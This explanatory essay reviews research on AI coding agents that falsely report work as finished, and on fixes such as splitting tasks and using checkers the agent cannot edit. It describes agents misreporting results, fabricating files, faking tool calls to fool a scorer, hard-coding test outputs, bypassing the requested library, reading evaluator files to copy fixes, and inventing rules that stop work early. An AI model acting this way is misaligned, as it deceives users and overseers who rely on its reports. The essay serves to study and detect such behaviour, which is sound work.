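Developers now look for this behaviour before release and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims. The card for Opus 5 warns that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also reports that models overclaim, and found more cheating on its hardest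 tasks.

In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of 100 runs. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of Anthropic's system card, gives it a much lower rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The two figures for Fable 5 can both be right because the tasks differ. The drop from 65.2% suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour on tasks like those they test, but a user can't assume that the 4.6% rate holds for a long review of someone else's files.

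A Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) ("Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users"), gives results from the system card for Mythos 5.2. In coding tests of medium and high complexity, the model left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. These figures concern p rather than overclaiming. An Anthropic spokesman suggested that complaints about unfinished tasks may come from excessive caution, because in long sessions Claude sometimes makes up rules and then follows them too strictly. That could explain why an agent stops at eight callers, but not why it would report twelve.

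### Instructions that leave no room for failure

Some possible causes are in the instructions and tools, which experimenters can change one at a time. Guo and colleagues did this with three of the models that had misreported most. Many of their tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room to say that the file wouldn't open. When they dropped the format requirement, the share of unreported failures fell in all three models, from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95.0% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%.

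An explicit instruction not to guess and to report anything unusual helped about as much. The three rates fell from 63.8% to 25.0%, from 83.3% to 50.0%, and from 77.5% to 30.0%.

They also removed the analysis step from the two-part tasks, so that the agent only had to download a file. The models then failed to report a missing download somewhat less often (the largest drop was from 90.0% to 70.0%, and the smallest from 62.5% to 60.0%), but they did not fabricate fewer files. A follow-up task seems to give the agent something else to report on, but it isn't what leads the agent to invent the file.

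Guo and colleagues also suspect that agents treat an error message as a minor problem because it arrives as one more line of text, with no instruction on how to respond. In a related test, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, they gave the agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure. This cut unreported failures from 92.5% to 25.0% when a reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when a download tool was missing. So the lack of an obvious way to report failure explains much of the behaviour in the first setting but very little in the second.

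These are the best-tested explanations, but they leave a lot of overclaiming unexplained. OverclaimBench's agents wrote free prose, had working tools and were asked directly to state their scope, but most of their incomplete reports were still misleading.

### Rewards for looking finished

The remaining explanations concern training. After a language model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that score well. If the scorer (a person, a program or another model) can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, training reinforces both.

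A constructed example shows how the incentive works. An agent in training has updated eight of the twelve callers. The grader gives 1 for a report of full success, h for an honest report of partial success, and 0 for a false claim that it catches, which it does with probability c. Claiming all twelve earns 1 − c on average, and admitting that four remain earns h. The false claim pays better whenever

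c < 1 − h

If honest partial reports score 0.3, the grader has to catch more than 70% of false claims before honest reports score higher on average than false ones. A grader that sees only the final message will catch very few of them.

Smyth and colleagues call this specification gaming, which means satisfying a measure while missing its purpose. They cite experiments showing that human raters overestimate how factual assertive answers are, and that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing its evaluators without making it correspondingly more correct. These results support parts of the explanation and make it plausible, but they come from other tasks and don't show that the same pressure caused the false claims in OverclaimBench.

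Letting the grader see the whole trajectory should raise c, but how finely the grader scores is a separate choice. A grader can read every step and still return one score for the whole run, which reinforces the bad steps in a successful run along with the good ones. Agents can also tamper with the trajectory. During a 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some agents expected the scorer to inspect their trajectories and tried out ways of altering them. METR's investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

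If gaming the grader and overclaiming have the same cause, models that game the grader more should also overclaim more. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports on tests by the startup Gray Swan, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 exploited gaps in the scoring at a rate of 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. But none of these models was tested in OverclaimBench, so the two sets of results can't be compared model by model.

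### A habit that holds until the work gets tedious

False claims could also arise even if training never rewarded them. Suppose that all the training tasks were short enough that the agent always did the work it reported. "Do the work and say so" and "say that the work is done" would then have produced identical behaviour and scores. A model could have learned either one, and nobody would notice which until it was given a task such as a folder of 240 proofs, where doing the work takes much more effort than saying it is done. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

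The two explanations imply different fixes. If false claims earned reward, the developer needs a better grader. If they never came up in training, the grader may have been fine, and the developer needs longer and duller tasks on which the two habits lead to different actions. The available evidence mostly fits both explanations, including METR's finding that cheating is concentrated on its hardest tasks and the fact that simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation. Testing them would mean training models under different graders or on different tasks and then comparing their false-claim rates.

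The nearest thing to such a test comes from OpenAI. Its o3 model, released in 2025, made false claims about its own actions, such as saying it had used tools when it had not. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, which matches the first account, at least for that model. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In the constructed example, this reward sets h to 1.

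GPT-5 came after that change, and its results in Guo and colleagues' tests are uneven. It always reported when a file it was asked to download did not exist. But it did not report the failure in 62.5% of cases where the reading tool was broken and 72.5% where the download tool was missing. Guo and colleagues credit OpenAI's training against deception for its better results. If they are right, the training worked on one kind of impossible task but carried over poorly to similar ones.

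The three GPT-5.6 models, released later still, claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Counting omissions, 93.6% of the incomplete runs were misleading. These tasks were feasible, which makes the remedy harder to apply. An agent should get full reward for admitting failure when the task was impossible, but full reward for admitting that four callers remain would also teach it to stop after eight. The GPT-5.6 results show that the problem persisted after OpenAI's intervention, but not how much the intervention helped, because nobody has run o3, or a GPT-5.6 trained without the intervention, on the same folders.

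## When does splitting a code change into steps get more of it done?

Splitting work into steps can raise the completion rate p, which makes more "done" reports true. It helps most when someone knows the steps in advance and has a good check for each one. Code changes often lack both, and the measured gains on code are modest.

The system's developer can set the list of steps in advance, the agent can write it when it starts, or a separate planning model can write it.

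Each step also needs an input. For the currency change, the input may be the whole conversation so far, or only a short brief with the relevant file and the function's new form. A subagent, which is a second agent that does part of the task and returns a summary, usually works from such a brief. When the step ends, the system has to determine whether it succeeded. It can run a test, search for leftover calls, have another model check the work, or just accept the agent's own report. If it finds that the step failed, it can retry the step, revise the rest of the plan, or stop and tell the user.

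### Twenty steps at 95%

Let s be the probability that the agent gets one step right. If the steps are independent and nothing checks them, the probability that all n steps are right is sⁿ. For twenty steps at 95% each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Splitting the job doesn't change this figure by itself, because an agent that does the same twenty steps in one go has the same chance of getting them all right. Splitting can help by raising s, since the agent has less to keep track of in each step, or by letting a check catch errors before more work depends on them.

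Suppose a check accepts all right work and a share b of wrong work (its false-pass rate), and the agent redoes each rejected step until the check accepts it. An attempt produces accepted right work with probability s and accepted wrong work with probability (1 − s)b. Otherwise the check rejects it and the agent tries again. The probability that an accepted step is right is therefore

s / (s + (1 − s)b)

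This is the formula for report reliability R, with s in place of p and b in place of q. Both formulas give the share of good items among those that got through.

With s = 0.95 and b = 0.2, an accepted step is right about 99% of the time, and all twenty are right about 81% of the time. With b = 0.8, all twenty are right only about 44% of the time. The table also shows the results when the same kind of check runs once, at the end, and a rejection sends the agent back to the beginning.

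| When the check runs | b | All twenty steps right | Steps carried out, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 36% | 20 |
| Once, at the end | 0.2 | 74% | 41 |
| After every step | 0.2 | 81% | 21 |
| Once, at the end | 0.8 | 41% | 23 |
| After every step | 0.8 | 44% | 20 |

At b = 0.2, most of the gain comes from checking and retrying at all. Checking after every step adds seven points and halves the work. But the advantage grows with the length of the task. With a hundred steps and b = 0.2, a single check at the end gives about a 3% chance that everything is right, compared with about 35% for a check after every step.

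A weak check achieves little, however often it runs. If the only check is the agent's word that a step is finished, b is the agent's false-claim rate for single steps. Tests that the agent writes for itself may not be much better. The FeatureArc figures given earlier imply that such tests accepted about 70% of the stages that failed the hidden tests.

The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that retries are independent. An agent that has misunderstood a step will probably misunderstand it again. If it always gets a particular step wrong and b = 0.2, the check has a 20% chance of accepting each wrong attempt, so the probability that it accepts one within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A cap on retries limits this risk, but only if the system reports the step as failed when it reaches the cap.

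The formula also leaves out errors between steps. If the list of steps is complete with probability a, and correct steps fit together with probability g, the success rate has to be multiplied by both a and g. With a = 0.8 and g = 0.9, the 81% becomes 58%, and checking steps individually can't recover that loss.

### A puzzle with a million moves

The most impressive result for splitting comes from a task where a and g are both 1. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player has three pegs and must move a stack of disks to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 moves, a little over a million. In earlier experiments, language models that had to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or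 six disks but failed almost every time with more.

MAKER makes a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next call. No call includes the full history, so a long history can't distract the model.

For each move, the program keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. To see why this works, take the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same alternative. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong in that sequence gives one that the wrong answer wins, and the first is (s/(1 − s))ᵏ times as likely as the second. These are therefore the odds that the winner is right, and the probability is

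sᵏ / (sᵏ + (1 − s)ᵏ)

So voting acts like a check with a false-pass rate of ((1 − s)/s)ᵏ⁻¹. With s = 0.95 and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the rate is about 0.3%, and twenty steps all succeed 99.7% of the time. If the model errs once in a thousand moves, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing a million-move solution without error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The actual run used a lead of three and made no errors.

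This works only if s is above one half and the errors in different votes are independent. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two runs never erred on the same move. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such shared errors, MAKER discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) and asks again, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding malformed answers instead of repairing them also reduced the number of moves on which both votes were wrong.

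Very little of this applies to code. The prompt gave the strategy, so the model didn't have to work out the steps. Each position fits in a few lines and has one right next move under that strategy, and a million right moves are certain to solve the puzzle. Votes are also easy to count because two calls that agree produce the same move, whereas two correct versions of a function may not share a single line. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece, because long answers rarely match.

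The MAKER paper distinguishes executing a strategy from finding one, and says that MAKER tests only execution. It leaves open whether there are important problems that can't feasibly be split this finely. In the invoice example, updating a known caller is execution. Finding all twelve callers is also part of the job, and repeated voting on the eight known ones would not reveal the other four.

### Planner, editor, verifier

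Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEdit*, tried splitting on real code edits. Their system divides each edit among three agents, all running on GPT-4.1:

- The planner reads the instruction and the code and writes a plan, which lists the changes to make, where to make them and what must stay the same. It writes no code.
- The editor applies the listed changes literally and leaves everything else alone.
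- The verifier runs the tests.

If a test fails, a program with fixed rules turns the raw output into a short diagnosis that gives the expected value, the actual value and a suggested repair. The editor then tries again, for at most three rounds.

The researchers compared SAFEdit with a single agent that reasons, edits and runs the tests in one loop. Both used the same model, tests and limit on rounds. On 445 tasks from EditBench, a collection of edits that developers requested in their own editors, SAFEdit completed 68.6% and the single agent 60.0%. SAFEdit completed more tasks in all five instruction languages, with leads ranging from 5.7 percentage points in Russian to 12.4 in Spanish.

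SAFEdit passed the tests on its first try in 51.2% of tasks, and later rounds added 17.4 points. The single agent could also run the tests and try again, so that gain isn't evidence for splitting. Tarshish and colleagues don't give the single agent's first-try rate, so we can't tell whether the planner improved the initial edit. They also didn't run SAFEdit without the planner, or give the single agent the short diagnoses in place of raw test output, so the 8.6-point lead could come from the planning, the separate roles, the diagnoses or some mixture.

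Real retries fall short of the formula. If a second attempt had been independent of the first, one retry would have raised the first-try rate of 51.2% to about 76%. SAFEdit reached only 68.6% with all its rounds, presumably because the tasks that failed once were the harder ones.

The verifier also ran the same tests that decided the final score, so b was zero for that score, and the agents stopped only when they had passed or run out of rounds. A developer who asks for a new feature rarely has a complete set of tests for it beforehand. The tasks were also small, mostly changes within one file. Tarshish and colleagues leave edits that must spread across files to future work, and agents tend to miss callers in those edits.

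### Plans that agents write and then ignore

A system like SAFEdit makes the editor follow the plan, but many coding agents write a plan into their own context and then carry on as usual. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow these plans. Three mid-sized models worked on four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. Each model worked in an ordinary loop without a plan, in the same loop with a plan it had written, and under programs that enforce a plan. The most successful of these programs on the bug reports was the hierarchical one, in which an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals and hands each to a worker.

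| SWE-bench Verified | Kept to its own plan | Solved, no plan | Solved, plan as advice | Solved, hierarchical plan enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5% | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

A run counts as keeping to the plan if its actions match all the planned steps in order, with extra actions allowed in between. Runs kept to longer plans less often. Qwen kept to 47.9% of its shortest plans, 22.3% of those with four or five steps and 13.6% of those with six or seven. These rates are rough, because the matching program agreed only weakly with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.31 and 0.34) on a sample of household tasks from another benchmark. The two annotators agreed with each other about as weakly (0.35).

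Writing a plan made little difference to the success rate for two of the models and raised the third's by about four points. Enforcing a hierarchical plan helped all three. But the researchers picked that pattern as the best of four based on results from these same tasks, which slightly overstates its benefit. With the other three enforced patterns, DeepSeek solved between 37.2% and 40.0% of the tasks, about as many as with no plan. So the benefit depends on which structure the program enforces, and the weaker models seem to gain more.

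Enforcement also doesn't guarantee that every step gets done. The program hands out every step in order, but a worker may run out of its allotted actions before finishing. On the household tasks, agents with hierarchical plans completed between 79% and 85% of the planned steps, but finished the entire plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks. A model's ratings of plan quality had almost no correlation with success on those tasks.

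According to *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a plan can help a coding agent even when the agent follows it loosely. The paper analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, with four older models. The standard plan is to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and test the fix. All four models solved fewer problems without this plan, and the results dropped most for the two DeepSeek models, which had followed it least. Repeating the plan every five steps helped, which suggests that agents partly lose track of it as the record of the run grows.

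More steps were not always better. When Liu and colleagues told agents to run the project's existing tests before doing anything else, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer problems, probably because long test output distracted it from the bug. An incomplete plan, with one phase removed, could do more damage than no plan. (For DeepSeek-R1 much of that damage came from malformed commands rather than poor repairs.)

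The agents also solved some problems only without the plan. In those cases, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test for the bug, and the agent then spent the run trying to pass it. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. The retry formula assumes that a check accepts all correct work, but here the check rejected it. After repeated runs to rule out luck, only 4 to 16 of 497 problems per model still fit this pattern, and Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the solutions were in the model's training data.

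### What gets lost between steps

A narrow brief keeps a subagent focused but can leave out something it needs. In a case from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), agents were rebuilding a Python library whose specification required certain information to be available to any program that imports the library. The subagent responsible for that part was never told to update the list of exported names, so it returned the file unchanged. Its work would have passed a check against the brief but failed one against the user's request.

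Making the brief longer isn't an easy fix, because it can bring back the clutter that splitting was meant to remove. In another case, the system gathered so many findings that the instructions for the implementing agent ran to 80,000 characters.

Agents that work at the same time can also interfere with each other. Two subagents in the same study each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own test files. Other faults appear only when the parts are combined. One combined program had nine failures in its first test, and the main agent had to reconcile the mismatched parts. In another case, four subagents wrote separate modules, and the main agent checked the combined program's ordinary output but not its error messages. It declared the task complete even though it already knew that some of the error output was simplified.

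The invoice change could fail in the same way. Suppose one subagent makes `send_invoice` expect a currency code such as "EUR", and another updates the checkout module to pass a currency object. Each subagent tests its own module with a stand-in for the other, and both sets of tests pass. The first real foreign order then fails. Only a test that runs the two modules together would catch this, and it can't run until both are finished.

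*WideSWE* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require coordinated changes across several repositories. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol fixed at least one of the target repositories in 83.33% of tasks but completed the whole task less often. Some runs fixed one repository fully and another only in part.

The benchmark also separates two kinds of failure that need different remedies. In 52.34% of Gemini's failed runs, the agent identified the necessary work but did not deliver it. A checklist should help there. In another 37.38%, the agent did not recognise everything that had to change. Splitting the change into steps does not help with that, because nobody checks a step that is missing from the list.

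### Paying for more agents

All of these drawbacks count against splitting in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs from scratch, which gives subagents plenty to divide, and scored the results with hidden tests. One setup used a single agent. In the other, the main agent could delegate and always did, typically to between 7 and 10 subagents.

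In ProgramBench, an agent must recreate an existing program. On 30 of its tasks, drawn at random, subagents raised the average score by 1.2 to 4.7 points over a single agent, depending on the model, but cost 2.6 to 3.2 times as much. On 30 tasks from a second benchmark, NL2Repo, the gain was 2.9 points at 3.8 times the cost. When Lyu and colleagues compared the setups at equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so a user who tries each setup once will learn very little about which is better.

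The subagents' early lead depended on whether the tests required the modules to be connected. NL2Repo's hidden tests check each module separately, and after five minutes the team of subagents had passed 47.2% of the tests, compared with 16.9% for the single agent. ProgramBench's tests run the complete program, and neither setup had passed any after five minutes. The subagents' modules could not pass these tests until the main agent had written the file that connects them. It did so after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for the single agent. A progress report that counted finished modules would have made the team look far ahead on both benchmarks.

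Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they raised the average score on sixteen of these tasks by 8.8 points, at almost four times the cost. But the single agents had stopped early on these tasks. Lyu and colleagues read 17 of the single-agent runs, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. One agent rebuilding a database tool never connected it to a database.

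So they gave the single agent an extra one-sentence instruction to try out every part of the original program first and to compare its own version against the results before finishing. That raised the average score by 6.7 points at one and a half times the usual cost. A few tasks account for most of the improvement (the median gain was 1.3 points, against 4.9 with subagents). Still, it suggests that part of the benefit of subagents comes from extra checking, which one agent can do more cheaply. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, single agents worked for longer before stopping, the gain from subagents fell to 2.8 points, and the extra instruction no longer helped.

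Starting with an empty conversation also accounts for some of the benefit. In runs of many hours, Lyu and colleagues cleared a single agent's conversation every three hours and let it continue from the code. In all six comparisons, agents with cleared conversations improved the program faster over the first hour than agents that kept theirs. In one comparison, the agent that kept its conversation spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed exactly the same tests. The agents with cleared conversations reread the manual, tried a wider range of options and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. In the other five comparisons, the final scores were close.

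## Which checks do not depend on the agent's word?

An agent partly decides a test's result if it wrote the test or can run it repeatedly while adjusting the code, so a pass may not be independent evidence. The table orders the common checks by how little control the agent has over them.

| Check | Who controls it | What a pass establishes | How wrong work can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent wrote | The agent | The code does what the agent expected, on inputs it chose | The tests and the code contain the same mistake |
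| Tests the agent can see | The user, but the agent can read and run them | The code handles those particular cases | The agent fits the code to the cases |
| Held-out tests | The user alone | The code handles cases the agent could not fit it to | The tests leave out part of the request |
| A check of the real end state | A separate program that the agent cannot edit | A stated condition held when the program looked | The condition is too weak |

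Checks lower in the table are harder for the agent to influence, but not necessarily more thorough. For example, a held-out suite of three tests will accept a lot of wrong work, so the false-pass rate b has to be measured for each check.

### Tests the agent writes for itself

If an agent finds only eight of the callers of `send_invoice`, it will test only those eight, and all its tests will pass. Tests that an agent writes for its own code can catch a slip, such as a misspelled name, but not a wrong assumption behind both the code and the tests.

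Tests that an agent writes may not improve its code much. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) ran a simple agent on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent solved 74.4% of the tasks and wrote at least one new test file in 83% of them. With GPT-5.2, it wrote one in only 3 tasks but still solved 71.8%.

The researchers then told two models to write a test and two others not to.

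| Model | New instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as intended | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test | 322 | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test | 185 | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 342 | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Write no tests | 376 | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

In the tasks where test writing changed as intended, an average of 83.2% kept the same result. Most of the changes in the other tasks are probably noise. GPT-5.2 started writing tests in 322 tasks, and the result changed in 11% of them, with 18 newly solved and 18 newly failed. The result also changed in 10% of the 175 tasks where it wrote no tests in either run, so adding tests changed the result about as often as running the agent again did.

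Both models solved a few fewer tasks without tests, so removing them may have done slight harm. But the new instruction also left out a line telling the agent to test edge cases, which could have contributed to the difference.

The tests were often weak. They printed values more often than they asserted what the values should be. A test that only prints a total won't fail when the total is wrong, so the agent has to judge whether the number is right. "My tests pass" may then mean little more than that the tests ran. The study scored the code, not the agents' reports, so it gives evidence about the completion rate p but not the false-claim rate q.

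### Tests the agent can see

When the user supplies the tests, the agent can't choose easy ones, but it can still write code that passes those tests and does little else correctly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far this goes on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has visible tests that exercise one feature at a time and held-out tests that combine the same features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification tells the agent to expect such combinations.

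Nearly all the agents eventually passed almost all the visible tests, but they scored much lower on the held-out tests. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points.

The worst case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" computed a fingerprint of the source code it received, looked it up in the table, and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program supervising the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the lookup table.

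Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added. Much of the gap between the two scores seems to be ordinary inability, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it "reward hacking". When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely moved on several others. So the gap shows how far passing the visible tests overstates how well the code works, whatever the reason.

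The overstatement tends to be worse in larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Human supervision doesn't remove the problem if the tests miss a kind of error. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Opus 4.6 had built under continuous supervision. It passed all of GCC's "torture" suite, more than 900 demanding C programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's held-out tests. It handled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that passes three arguments to a function that takes two, because the torture suite checks only that valid programs run correctly.

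### A hidden suite the agent can run

Hiding the test code isn't enough if the agent can still run the tests and see the results. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two agents a working data table for web pages built with the React framework and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line program, one on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5. A suite of 222 tests operated the finished table in a browser. A library can't display itself, so the tests ran on a small demo page that was supposed to use the library.

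Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

- The agent had no access to the suite.
- The agent could run the suite and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The instructions described the suite as a development aid and not the goal.
- The agent had the same access, but the researchers removed that warning and some other guidance.

| Condition | Claude: tests passed | Claude: runs that bypassed the library | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: runs that bypassed the library |
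|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Access, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Access, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without access, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries, with between 33 and 74 behaviours missing. With access, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222. (In the twelfth, the agent never ran the suite, and delivered a real library that scored 161.)

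Ma and colleagues then examined four features of each library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. In seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, the demo page implemented at least one of these features itself. The library either had no code for that feature or had code that the demo never called. One GPT-5.5 run delivered no library, only a demo page in a single 1,758-line file.

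To confirm that the code was unused, the researchers replaced it with code that does nothing and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run that had scored just as well, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. A user can check any delivered component this way by disabling it and seeing whether any tests fail.

The closing messages did not reveal the difference. In the run with no library, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented the table's building blocks, sorting, selection and resizing. In another run, GPT-5.5 declared the component library complete although the library lacked three of the four parts. A user who checked these reports against the test score would have found that the score supported them.

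The experiment covers one task with three runs in each cell, which is too little to show how common the behaviour is, and Claude avoided it every time the warning was present. But the written instructions in all 18 runs asked for reusable building blocks, and no test checked for them.

### Patches that stop the crash

Security repairs show what properly held-out tests can add. A vulnerability report often comes with a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. Many benchmarks accept a repair if that input no longer crashes the program. *PatchBench* (2026) tested Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on one such benchmark, SEC-bench, where it passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks. The paper warns that a patch may suppress the crash without fixing the flaw, and that the agent may have memorised the published fix.

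*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) applied a stricter standard to 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. When maintainers fix a bug, they often add tests that define how the corrected code should behave. The researchers withheld those tests from the agent and ran them on its patch afterwards.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the project's older tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
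|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped 101 of the 112 crashes, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. The projects' older tests hardly separated good patches from bad ones.

A bug in PHP, a language for web servers, shows how a patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. PHP's `range` function builds a list of numbers between two endpoints, and the call `range(9.9, [])` crashed it because the second endpoint is a list. The maintainers corrected the condition that decides how to treat mixed inputs. A more defensive patch, which rejected any mixture of types with an error, would also stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But it would break `range(9.9, '0')`, a valid call in which PHP should convert the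 text '0' to a number. One of the maintainers' new tests checks that call.

Some of the 33 patches may be acceptable, because a strict test can reject good work. *CWE-bench* (2026), another security benchmark, warns about checks that reject correct patches for differing from the expected fix. In one of Le and colleagues' trial runs, the agent and the maintainers had both edited the same test file. The benchmark could not add the maintainers' tests to the changed file, so it scored a correct repair as a failure. The researchers now restore such files before running the tests.

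The gap was smaller in a different set of bugs. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each exploit with tests of normal behaviour for 100 vulnerabilities in Python projects. Those tests rejected 15 (about 13%) of the 119 patches that had stopped the exploit. The researchers judged 98 of the remaining 104 equivalent to the developers' own patches, so six doubtful patches passed both checks.

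Holding tests out also takes care. In an early version of Le and colleagues' setup, the agent had full permissions in a folder containing the evaluator's files. It read the configuration, found the maintainers' patch and reproduced it exactly. In other runs, an agent fetched the official fix from the web or found a closely related one in the project's history. All of these patches would appear as successes in a table of results.

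### A checker the worker cannot edit

A user can also stop relying on the agent's message to know when work is finished. In August 2026, DeepSeek released a program for running agents in a loop. Its documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites the program as an example of common practice and proposes an alternative with three parts: a worker that attempts the job, a gate that determines whether the job is done, and a budget that limits the attempts.

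The gate that checks the work must be independent of the agent that did it. Independence here means three conditions: the gate and the agent are separate objects, the gate reads the files but never the agent's account of what it did, and the agent cannot write to the place where the gate's code and reference data are stored. A validation script in the same project as the work usually fails the last condition, because an agent that can edit the code can edit the script too.

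They then prove that if the system reports a job as done, its log contains a passing verdict from the gate for every step. The proof follows the program's control flow. The program can reach "done" only through a gate's verdict, and no decision along the way uses the worker's claim. Each log entry also contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so an outsider can detect a partial edit.

A second theorem says that the process always stops, even though a failure late in the job can reopen an earlier step and restore its attempts. The most important condition is that the whole job shares one budget for such repairs. If each step had its own, two steps could keep reopening each other forever. With at most R repairs in total, and at most mᵥ attempts at step v, the number of attempts is at most

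(R + 1) × Σ mᵥ

If the invoice change has four steps with three attempts each and the job allows two repairs, the agent makes at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts.

The first theorem guarantees that a verdict exists but not that it is right. Suppose the gate for the invoice change is this command, which passes if a search of the `src` folder finds no call in the old form:

```
! grep -rn "send_invoice(order)" src/
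```

It would catch the four missed callers from the original example. But it would also pass if the agent deleted the checkout module, and it would not catch an old call written as `send_invoice(purchase)`.

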